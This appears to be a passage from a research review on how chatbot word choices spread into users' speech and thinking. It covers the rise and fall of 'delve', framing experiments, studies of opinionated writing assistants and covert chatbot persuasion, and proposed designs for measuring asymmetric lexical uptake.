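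Bestvater and colleagues also counted 27 words and phrases typical of AI, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "testament", in pages published since ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 26 a year later. By the time "delve" peaked in podcasts, people who had never used a chatbot could have been reading these words regularly. In Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026), the psychologist Roger Kreuz attributes changes in speech to the time people spend reading and listening to AI-generated content.

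The podcast data can't separate these routes, because nobody recorded which speakers used chatbots. The stronger effect in science and technology podcasts doesn't help much, because their hosts and guests probably chat with models more than sports commentators do, but they also read more text by models and spend more time with other people who use them. The 496-person experiment shows that chatting with a model can by itself change the words people use minutes later, but not how much of the rise in podcasts came from such chats.

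Anderson and colleagues argue that to establish the cause, researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years, recording what they read, how they use AI and how their vocabulary changes. A simpler first step would be to ask podcast hosts when they started using chatbots. If chatting with a model matters most, each host's vocabulary should shift soon after that date. If reading or other people matter more, hosts who never use chatbots should show about the same rise as those who do.

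### The fall of "delve"

In podcasts, the gap between "delve" and its control peaked around the middle of 2024 and then closed. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that the word also became much rarer in scientific abstracts soon after people pointed out its overuse in early 2024. The use of "significant", a less conspicuous word that ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. In biomedical abstracts, Anderson and colleagues report that "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025.

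People may have avoided "delve" because it had come to sound like a machine. But while they were learning to distrust the word, they were also seeing it less often, because newer models used it less. When GPT-3.5 edited abstracts, it multiplied the odds that one contained "delve" by about 380. GPT-4o, which became free to use in May 2024, multiplied them by about 40. GPT-5 reduced the odds to about 0.7 times their original level, so it used the word less than people did.

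With less exposure, a word should drift back to its old level but no lower. By the last six months of the data, which ended in April 2026, "delve" had fallen below its control in science and technology, education, business and the general sample, which suggests that people were avoiding it. This evidence has weaknesses. By then the controls were predicting more than three years ahead, and small errors can grow over that time. If some hosts were reading introductions written by GPT-5, "delve" could have fallen below its old level without any speaker avoiding it. And the largest fall was in the general sample, where the word had barely risen. Perhaps people who had never started using it more heard that it was a sign of AI and stopped using it anyway.

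Other words provide a better test of whether lower exposure is enough to make speakers drop a word. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that early models overused, yet "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their controls in podcasts. If lower exposure were enough, their use should have started to fall too. They have had less publicity than "delve", which fits the idea that speakers drop words they recognise as typical of language models. However, people may still be meeting them in older text and in the output of other companies' models.

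There is also some direct evidence that people became wary of "delve". In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without words that ChatGPT overuses. Participants tended to prefer the version without these words when the other version had "delve" in its first sentence, but they showed no such preference for the remaining abstracts. Juzek and Ward decided to analyse the "delve" abstracts separately only after noticing how many there were, so this result needs repeating.

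It is hard to tell from web text whether people are avoiding words typical of AI. The 27 typical words and phrases fell from 28 to 26 per 10,000 words between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, although the share of AI-written pages was still growing. Bestvater told SFGATE that writers may be trying to sound less like AI, and mentioned people who now avoid em dashes. The decline could also come from newer models using the typical words less. Em dashes kept rising, from 8.6 to 11.2 per 10,000 words over the same period, so any avoidance by writers hasn't been enough to offset the growth in AI text.

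People who avoid a word because models use it have also been influenced by models. A lecturer who has said "delve" for 30 years and stops for fear of sounding like ChatGPT has changed how they speak because of it, as the Welsh learners did because of their interviewer. The fall of "delve" is still mildly reassuring for anyone worried about models' influence on language, because it suggests that people can give up a word once they know where it came from.

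Recognition can also protect people only from words they notice. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* identified slightly over a thousand words whose use in papers had probably shifted because of models. These are a tiny part of scientific vocabulary but far more than anyone could watch for, and they include "establish", which few people would associate with models.

Researchers will also find later changes harder to trace. For about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, most chatbot users talked to a single model whose word choices were unusually distinctive. They now use models from several companies, so a word that becomes popular in speech is less likely to have one obvious source.

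## Whether taking up a word changes what a person thinks

A speaker who picks up "delve" from a chatbot has changed how they talk, though probably not what they think. But someone who starts to call their worries an "anxiety disorder" may decide to see a doctor. Most of the evidence that people take up models' words concerns words like "delve" and "mug". To show that a model has influenced people's thinking, researchers also need evidence that a word conveys a view and that people who encounter the word adopt that view.

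### Neutral, classifying and judging words

The choice between "cup" and "mug" is nearly neutral. Even if no two words are exact synonyms, hardly anyone's opinions depend on the difference between these two.

Other words classify what they describe. A person who lies awake thinking about work and calls it "worry" will probably expect it to pass when work gets easier. If they call it an "anxiety disorder", they have classed it as a medical condition, with a diagnosis and treatments.

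Many words also express a judgement about what they classify. "Baby" and "fetus" may refer to the same thing, but "baby" suggests that it has the moral claims of a person, while "fetus" leaves this open. Calling someone's behaviour "micromanagement" both classifies and criticises it.

In a picture game run by Yakura and colleagues, people who had picked up the word "mug" from a chatbot kept using it after the conversation. The researchers chose pairs of words that differed as little as possible in meaning, so participants who switched from "cup" to "mug" had no opinion to change. The game therefore can't show what happens with words that differ more in meaning.

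People may take up contested or diagnostic terms at a different rate from everyday words like "mug". Few people mind saying "mug", but an opponent of abortion may refuse to say "fetus", and people who have been struggling to describe how they feel might take up "anxiety disorder" more readily than "mug". Those who adopt a word that implies a judgement may also mostly be people who already agreed with the judgement.

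### What hearing a word can do

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated about 41 miles per hour on average, compared with 34 for those who read that they "hit" each other. In a second experiment, students came back a week later and said whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed" said they had seen some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed.

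The students only read the verb and answered with a number or a yes or no, so a word can affect what people report remembering even if they never use it. They may also have treated the word as information, since a student unsure of the speed could reasonably assume that a researcher who wrote "smashed" knew the crash was bad. A user might likewise assume that a chatbot has good grounds for saying "anxiety disorder".

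In her 1980 study of "baby" and "fetus", Brenda Danet examined a trial in which choosing between the two words came close to answering the question before the jury. In 1975, a Boston jury convicted the obstetrician Kenneth Edelin of manslaughter after an abortion. The prosecution argued that Edelin had removed a living child and failed to care for it. Edelin believed that the fetus could not have survived, and maintained that no person had ever existed. Danet showed how important the choice of word was to each side's strategy.

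Nobody can know what the jurors who heard these words would have decided if both sides had said "fetus". The lawyers who used the words chose them to suit a case they were already making.

In-Mind's *Foetus or child?*, an article by psychologists about their own studies, reports that participants saw a "foetus" as lacking human traits compared with a "child". This suggests that the two terms carry different views. However, the researchers supplied the terms, so the result doesn't show that people who adopt either term change their minds about abortion.

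### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested whether a metaphor could change what people wanted to do about a problem. They had 485 students read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the students who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed reforms such as better schools. In a second experiment, the reports differed in only one word, and the figures were 71% and 54%.

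Participants read these words but didn't have to use them. They came closest to using them in a third experiment, in which they wrote down a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report with neither word in it. This time, almost identical proportions of the two groups proposed enforcement (64% and 65%). Bringing a word to mind was evidently not enough to change what people proposed when they weren't applying it to crime. Similarly, a chatbot could make "micromanagement" come to mind more easily without changing how a user sees their boss.

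Other researchers have had trouble repeating the main result. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments in which participants read a report that called crime a beast, a virus or a "problem", then ranked five policies. The word had no detectable effect on the rankings, even in the largest experiment, which had 1,026 participants. In the two experiments that also asked for preferences beforehand, reading the report moved people toward enforcement whichever word it contained.

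Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that both teams had misclassified one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. The teams had counted these as enforcement, but people in a new survey rated them closer to reform. After Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the policy, people who had read "beast" were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement than those who had read "virus". This difference appeared both in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one that Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran.

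The survey gave them a good reason to reclassify the policy, but the result depends heavily on that change. Under the old classification, the combined data suggested the opposite, that "virus" made people favour enforcement. Even under the new one, the combined figures were 34.0% for "beast" and 29.6% for "virus", a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap became statistically significant only in a model that also included characteristics such as sex and political affiliation.

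A further experiment with 521 people is better evidence because it left out the disputed policy. Participants chose between more street patrols and better education. Among those who had read "beast", 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who had read "virus". The difference was only just statistically significant.

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, also had an ambiguous result. Among 115 German speakers, those who read the beast metaphor proposed significantly more enforcement only when the analysis left out the quarter of answers that gave equal weight to enforcement and reform. The original study had included such answers.

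Metaphors seem to have some effect on political views. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled experiments with 34,783 people and found that metaphorical words shifted beliefs and attitudes compared with non-metaphorical wording. Metaphorical concepts had a larger effect. For example, a journalist can treat an election as a race by reporting only who is ahead, without using any racing words. A chatbot could convey a view in the same way, without any distinctive word for the user to take up.

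For "beast" and "virus", an effect of a few percentage points is more plausible than the original 18. Some evidence also suggests that any effect doesn't depend on people taking up the word. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined three experiments with 1,123 people and found that about 35% couldn't recall the metaphor shortly afterwards. Those who remembered it were no more likely than those who didn't to choose the policy that matched it. Their earlier paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), also reported an effect on people who had forgotten the word. People who can't recall "beast" even when prompted are unlikely to have adopted it as their own word for crime.

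### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Using a word might still affect people in ways that reading it doesn't. Experiments with AI writing assistants come closer to testing this, because participants put the model's words into their own text.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested continuations, which they could accept word by word. For 508 participants, the researchers had secretly set up the assistant to argue that social media is good, and for 491, that it is bad.

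In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small, but merely having an assistant can't explain them, because the two groups moved in opposite directions.

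The assistants had a larger effect on the posts, about 0.5 standard deviations, than on participants' opinions. Participants may therefore have accepted some sentences without believing them. Counting the model's words in the posts would have exaggerated how far their opinions had moved.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered follow-up experiments with 2,582 people. Participants again shifted their attitudes toward the assistant's position, and most were unaware of its bias. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed opinions more than pre-written arguments did, and warning people about the bias didn't prevent the change. The researchers attribute this to users in effect writing the biased views themselves.

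This is some of the best evidence that using a model's words can affect what a person thinks. Jakesch and colleagues mention a possible reason, the theory that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written that social media brings people together may conclude that they believe it.

But people may also pay more attention to a suggestion that appears while they are writing than to an argument they are given to read. The assistants supplied whole arguments, so if a participant accepted a sentence about lonely people finding friends online, the reason in it could have changed their mind, whatever its wording. An experiment on loaded words would have to keep the reasons the same and change only the term.

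### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments spent several minutes writing about one issue and gave their opinions soon afterwards. In everyday use, a chatbot is more likely to mention an issue briefly while helping with something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters, who first used a specially built chatbot for four weeks.

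For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. Everyone else used the ordinary version. At the end, some of these people also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

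| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a vote | 1 point | 21 points |

The 1-point shift has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true shift could be zero. Velez and colleagues also didn't decide to treat the answers as votes until after the experiment. They had planned in advance to measure the result in standard deviations, and by that measure it was just large enough to be statistically significant.

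The effect was small partly because 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered a mention of basic income. But even for people who did receive the covert arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot many chances to bring up basic income had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics gave it few, but their views didn't change more.

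The comparison may slightly understate the effect of covert persuasion, because people gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people who had talked about a suitable topic within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. That is less than a third of the effect of the open conversation, though the figure is only suggestive because these people weren't a random group.

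Chatbots can have a more lasting effect if people give a topic their full attention. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, close to what Jakesch and colleagues found on the same topic. Three weeks later, a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained.

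Participants in the covert experiment read the chatbot's arguments, but Velez and colleagues didn't report whether the participants took up its words. The experiment is still relevant to loaded words, because using "micromanagement" in passing is more like making a brief covert argument than debating openly. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of only 54 words per covert conversation and had little effect. A single word probably wouldn't have much more effect, unless people examine a word less critically than an argument.

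A loaded word is, however, easier to introduce than a covert argument. The chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up basic income. But if a user asks about a boss who checks everything, the chatbot has to call the behaviour something, so its choice of word can reach everyone who asks.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers randomly assigned whether people heard a loaded term from a model and then measured both whether they took it up and whether their attitudes changed. In such an experiment, participants could read about a fictional manager who demands a progress report every afternoon, then discuss with a chatbot what an employee should do. The chatbot would give everyone the same advice, but would call the manager's behaviour "micromanagement" with half the participants and "close supervision" with the other half.

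A week later, participants would describe the manager to someone else, which would measure uptake. They would also say whether the employee should complain, which would measure attitude. Half would give their opinion first, in case saying "micromanagement" affects it.

If more people in the "micromanagement" group thought the employee should complain, the term must have changed some people's attitudes. But it might have done so when they read it, whether or not they went on to use it. Comparing the people in that group who took up the word with those who didn't could be a badly misleading way to check this.

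Suppose that 1,000 people talk to the chatbot that says "micromanagement", and 400 of them already think the employee should complain. The word changes nobody's mind, but people who disapprove of the manager are more willing to use it, so 300 of the 400 who favour complaining take it up, compared with 150 of the other 600. Among the 450 people who take up the word, 67% favour complaining, compared with 18% of the 550 who don't. This strong correlation comes entirely from what people thought before the conversation.

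Something similar seems to have happened with the writing assistants, where Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted more suggestions when they probably already agreed with the assistant. Asking people for their opinions before the chat would help researchers account for this prior agreement, but not for every other difference between people. For example, someone who reads the chatbot's replies closely may be more likely both to remember the word and to be persuaded.

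To find out whether uptake itself matters, researchers would also have to randomize it while keeping what people read the same. Ostrand and colleagues' ordering agent did roughly this when it accepted only the names it used itself. In the manager experiment, researchers could ask everyone who had seen "micromanagement" to write a short summary afterwards, requiring a random half to use that word and letting the rest choose their own words.

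Researchers could then divide the difference in attitude between these two halves by the difference in uptake. If the requirement raised use of the word by 50 percentage points and support for complaining by 4 points, using the word would have raised support by 8 points among the people who used it only because they had to. Velez and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to account for people who never received the covert arguments.

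The calculation assumes that the requirement affects attitudes only by making people use the word. That could be wrong if people resent being told what to write, or take the instruction as a sign that "micromanagement" is the correct description. Required use may also have less effect than voluntary use, just as Kelman's seventh-graders changed their attitudes less under pressure.

The experiment would also have to be large. Reliably detecting a 4-point difference in support would take about 2,450 people in each half. If the requirement raised uptake by only ten points, as Ostrand and colleagues' agent did, the same effect of using the word would produce a difference of 0.8 points, and detecting that would take about 61,000 people in each half.

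If the experiment found that people's attitudes depended on which term the chatbot used, but not on whether they had to use the term themselves, then reading the word would be enough to change a person's view. Users who never repeated a model's words could be influenced as much as those who did.

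## How asymmetric entrainment could be measured at scale

The turn-by-turn measure that researchers have applied to chat logs can count overlap as copying when it comes from a shared topic, long messages or a user repeating their own words. A better measure would count only words that one side introduced and compare what the other side then says with what it would have said otherwise. Researchers have tried most parts of this measure, but combining them into one index of asymmetry is still a proposal.

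### Who said it first

*Towards alignment strategies in human-agent interactions based on measures of lexical repetitions* (Dubuisson Duplessis, Langlet and colleagues, 2021) came close to such a measure. Its free software, dialign, searches a transcript for runs of words that both speakers used, called shared expressions, and records who said each one first. In a conversation about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, a person asked about "the piece of cake" and the computer agent repeated the phrase, so dialign counts the person as its initiator.

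One study used software to track who initiated each shared expression in 84 negotiations between people, 154 negotiations between a person and an agent, and 16 conversations between a person and an agent about *Alice*. When two people negotiated, each initiated about half of the shared expressions. In both sets of conversations with agents, the agent initiated more than the person did. A simple comparison of the two speakers' vocabularies found no asymmetry in any of the three sets, so it missed this difference.

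However, hidden human operators controlled the agents, and in the negotiations the operators had to choose from prepared sentences. An agent that can't adopt a person's phrases will inevitably be the first to use most of the phrases they share.

The initiator's share also depends on how many expressions each side introduces. Suppose a model introduces 100 expressions and the user repeats 10 of them, while the user introduces 20 and the model repeats 10. Each side initiated half of the 20 shared expressions, even though the model repeated 50% of the user's expressions and the user repeated only 10% of the model's.

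Some shared expressions also arise without any contact between speakers. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) found that the phrases model agents shared in a picture-description game were similar in length and make-up to those shared in artificially paired dialogues, whose speakers had never talked to each other. A measure of uptake therefore needs a baseline for how often a speaker would have used the word anyway.

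Measuring asymmetric entrainment at scale also requires a way to tell whether the speakers meant the same thing. *Measuring and implementing lexical alignment* (Srivastava, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025) reviews existing measures and proposes criteria for better ones. Its definition requires the shared terms to refer to the same concepts, which software that matches strings of words can't confirm.

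### An index of asymmetry

The proposed measure starts from pairs of words that can refer to the same thing in the conversation, such as "seams" and "boundaries" for the divisions between parts of a program. The user could have chosen either word, so choosing the model's word is informative about influence. A word like "sorry", which dialign also counts, often has no obvious alternative.

The next step is to keep only cases where the user had used neither word before the model chose one, so that users who repeat their own word don't count.

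For each remaining case, researchers check which word the user chooses the next time they refer to the thing. Calling one word of the pair *w*, the measure is:

User uptake = P(user later says *w*, given that the model said *w*) − P(user later says *w*, given that the model said the alternative)

The second term is the baseline. In Yakura and colleagues' picture game, the two probabilities were 0.61 and 0.17, so user uptake was 0.44. A negative value would mean that users were avoiding the model's words.

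Model uptake is the same calculation with the roles exchanged, using cases in which the model had said neither word before the user chose one:

Model uptake = P(model later says *w*, given that the user said *w*) − P(model later says *w*, given that the user said the alternative)

Asymmetry = user uptake − model uptake

The result is positive if users move more and negative if the model does. The picture game doesn't measure how much the model moves, because the researchers fixed the chatbot's words in advance.

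Suppose an ordinary chatbot says "boundaries" 90% of the time after a user has said it, and 5% of the time after a user has said "seams". Model uptake is the difference, 0.85. If user uptake were 0.44, asymmetry would be −0.41, so the model would be adopting its users' words much more than they adopted its words. But if the chatbot keeps no record of the chat, its uptake in the next one is zero. In the picture game, user uptake was still 0.36 after participants had stopped talking to the chatbot. Asymmetry would then change from −0.41 during the chat to +0.36 afterwards, so researchers should calculate asymmetry separately for each period.

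Researchers should publish the uptake figure for each partner along with the difference between them, because the asymmetry would be zero both for two partners who each adopt 80% of the other's words and for two who adopt none.

### Why the model's choice should be random

Excluding cases in which the user has already said one of the words doesn't fully establish who is following whom, because a model can often predict which word a user prefers. Suppose 1,000 British and 1,000 American users ask a model how to get a wheelchair to the third floor. Based on spellings such as "colour", the model uses "lift" with 900 of the British users and 100 of the Americans, and "elevator" with the rest. Afterwards, 95% of the British users and 5% of the Americans say "lift", whichever word the model used.

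Of the 1,000 users who read "lift", 860 later say "lift". Of the 1,000 who read "elevator", 140 do. User uptake is the difference between the two rates, 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, even though the model changed nobody's words.

Researchers could compare British users only with other British users, but they couldn't control for every clue a model might pick up about a user. Choosing the model's word at random, as in the picture game, removes the problem because the word no longer depends on those clues. An uptake of 0.44 from a chat log would therefore be much weaker evidence of influence than the same figure from the game.

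Researchers can't randomly assign a user's words in a natural conversation, but they can change those words afterward and see how the model responds. They could copy a chat up to and including the message where the user introduces "boundaries", replace that word with "seams" in one copy, and let the model continue both. Any consistent difference in the model's wording would come from that substitution.

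A single laboratory game could measure entrainment in both directions. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) had people and language models play a version of the tangram game together, and criticised an earlier study in which the model always spoke and the person always listened. That arrangement can't show whether the model adopts anything from the person.

### Where the conversations could come from

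Four sources of data could support parts of the influence argument.

| Source | 1. Model introduced the word | 2. No use otherwise | 3. Use lasts and spreads | 4. Word carries a view | 5. Model shifts users more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public logs | Within a chat | No | Hardly | No | Suggestive, within a chat |
| Company logs with user histories | Within the product | Partly, if an update changes the model's words | In later chats only | No | Suggestive, within and between chats |
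| Donated chats, with other writing or speech | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly, if donors report their views | Suggestive |
| Randomised wording in a live product | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a follow-up outside the product | Yes, if the follow-up measures views | Yes, with copied chats for the model's side |

Public logs are the easiest to obtain. WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, has grown to several million, but most can't be used to measure uptake. According to *WildFeedback* (2024), most conversations in the original collection have a single turn, so the user never writes after seeing the model's words. Many others come from automated use. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with about 1.02 million English conversations from the larger collection and had 248,000 left after filtering out text with frequently repeated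 seven-word sequences.

Following a user from one chat to the next is harder still. The WildChat dataset identifies people only by a hashed IP address, and *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, notes that some addresses changed even during a conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, removed addresses that several people probably shared and were left with 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address.

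WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users were closest to Copilot's most active ones. Even among the least active users, programming accounted for 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. A word like "seams" would therefore come up more often in WildChat than in most people's chats.

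Company logs link each person's chats by account, so researchers can see whether a word reappears weeks later. They can also compare people who first ask about a topic before a model update with those who first ask after it. If the new model stops using "seams", the second group will read a different word for reasons unrelated to them. This is weaker evidence than assigning the word at random, because the update will also change much else about the model.

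Researchers using company logs would need to follow the same people before and after the update. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the behaviour of Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much over six months as that of individual users, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Newcomers could similarly make a word that the model uses often more common in a log, without any user having picked it up from the model.

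Neither kind of log shows what people say to other people, so volunteers could donate their chat histories along with old emails or recordings of meetings. Researchers could then check whether someone said "seams" before a chatbot did, and whether they say it to colleagues now. Volunteers could also include their chats with several companies' models. But people willing to share this much may not be typical, and their colleagues would have to agree to appear in the data.

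The strongest test would be to randomise wording in a live product. Whenever either of two words would do and the user had used neither, the product would pick one at random and otherwise continue the chat normally. Both parts of this design have precedents, since Yakura and colleagues randomised words in a short game and Velez and colleagues randomised a chatbot's arguments over eight weeks.

Derner and colleagues randomised a chatbot's whole style, making it either friendly or direct. The two groups of users wrote in almost the same style, with a similarity of 0.99 out of 1. Comparing users with each other is useful here because the groups should have differed if the chatbot's style had strongly affected theirs.

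### How many users it would take

In the picture game, the effect was so large that a small group could have detected it. Everyday effects are likely to be much smaller. Suppose that 2% of users who read "boundaries" in a chat write "seams" at some point in the following month, compared with 2.4% of those who read "seams". The number of users needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

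Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 is the multiplier that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for significance. The sum in brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0234, or 0.043. Dividing by 0.004 squared gives about 2,690, and multiplying that by 7.85 shows that the experiment would need about 21,100 users per group. By the same formula, detecting the difference between 58% and 23%, the rates after the picture game, would take fewer than 30 users per group.

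Those 20,000 should include users who never mention the divisions in a program again. If reading "seams" made people more likely to return to the subject, excluding those who didn't would make the groups differ in more than the word they had read.

Only some chats involve a topic where either word would be used. If one user in 100 asks a suitable question, finding 42,000 such users would take 4.2 million users in total. A large company could easily do this, but a university could not. Testing many pairs of words at once would reduce the number of users needed, because each user could contribute several cases, though cases from the same person provide less information than cases from different people.

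Even this experiment could miss an effect that matters. If it found no difference, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points, or 300,000 people among 100 million users who read the word.

The effects may be small, because users seem to settle into habits quickly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users and found that regular users typically settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five sessions. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions did so in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

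Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of early use from ordinary politeness with a statistical model that gave each user their own baseline. But polite users are also more likely to say "please" early on, so the model can't fully separate the two, and they acknowledge that the logs can't establish cause. Their findings also concern how people ask, not what they ask about. Users kept bringing new tasks, which is when people are most likely to need new words. An experiment should therefore include both new and established users and analyze each group separately.

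### Practical problems

A user who pastes text could seem to have taken up a word that they only copied. Zhu and colleagues worked with a version of WildChat that separates pasted material, such as an article to be summarised, from the user's own request. But that version covers only the first message of each chat, and uptake appears in later ones. Researchers could also delete long passages that match something the model wrote earlier, although this would miss text copied from another company's model. A user who asks "what do you mean by seams?" has typed the word without adopting it, so a person or program would have to check how the word is used to exclude such cases.

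Finding pairs of words automatically is difficult too. Blevins used WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, to select nouns that had alternatives. But words that WordNet groups together aren't interchangeable in every chat. "Report" can replace "account" when someone describes an accident, but not when they ask about their bank account.

A language model could judge each case in context, but people would have to check its judgements. Hicke and Tomlinson used one to decide whether a chat had completed the user's task. On a test sample, two people agreed with each other 62% of the time, and the model agreed with one of them 52% of the time and with the other 39%. They estimate that agreement with the model would be 72% and 81% on a typical mix of chats. Whether two words refer to the same thing may be easier to judge. Still, if the judging model missed more references in users' short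 messages than in the chat model's long ones, users would appear to move less than they do.

A model with memory across chats complicates both sides of the index. If it stores a note that someone says "boundaries", it may still use the word in the next chat, in which case its lasting uptake is no longer zero. Researchers would also have to search the person's whole history, including the stored notes, before concluding that the user had said neither word. Comparing users who have the memory feature with a random group who don't would show how much memory reduces the asymmetry.

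When people use several models, randomly assigning one product's users to different words gives a fair estimate of that product's effect, but it may understate the effect of models in general. If every other chatbot uses "seams", users who read "boundaries" in the experiment will soon see "seams" elsewhere, and the groups will differ little. The difference also shrinks if users pass their word on to colleagues in the other group, which companies could reduce by assigning each workplace a single word.

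Privacy is a problem for any study that follows people over time. Hicke and Tomlinson removed identifying details before analysis and reported only figures that combined more than 200 users. Public data is harder to protect, since WildChat's scrambled IP addresses could let anyone link a person's chats. *Trust No Bot* (2024) adds that the way the service collected its data may have drawn people to use it for sensitive tasks. An experiment on word choice needs much less information than a full transcript contains. A program on the user's device could count uses of "seams" and "boundaries" and send only the totals.

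Consent is harder, because telling people which words the experiment varies would probably change how they use those words. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, but that consent doesn't cover letting researchers alter them. Volunteers could agree to unspecified changes in wording, then learn the details after the experiment and have the option of withdrawing their data.

The risk of randomizing a model's word choices in a live product depends on the words. Reading "seams" instead of "boundaries" is unlikely to hurt anyone, and a model would have picked one of them anyway. Randomly telling frightened people that they are "catastrophizing" could do real harm, so researchers should test words like that on fictional cases. The words safest to study in a live product therefore reveal the least about influence on thought.

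### Telling coordination from influence

The timing of uptake and the listener matter more than its size. The table covers four possible results for a word assigned at random.

| User uptake in the chat | User uptake a month later | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| High | None | Coordination |
| High | Only in chats with the same model | Coordination, probably a resumed pact |
| High | With chatbots generally, but not with people | A lasting but limited influence, in which users have learned how to talk to chatbots |
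| High or low | With people who never used the model | Influence on the user's language |

The last result would be most convincing if those people used the other word themselves. Uptake in the chat doesn't need to be high, because someone might read "seams", not need the word again that day, and say it at work three weeks later.

To show that the model shifts users' word choice more than they shift its word choice, researchers would compare lasting uptake on each side. If users' uptake in conversations with colleagues is 0.05 after a month, and the model's uptake in new chats with other people is zero, there is a small asymmetry.
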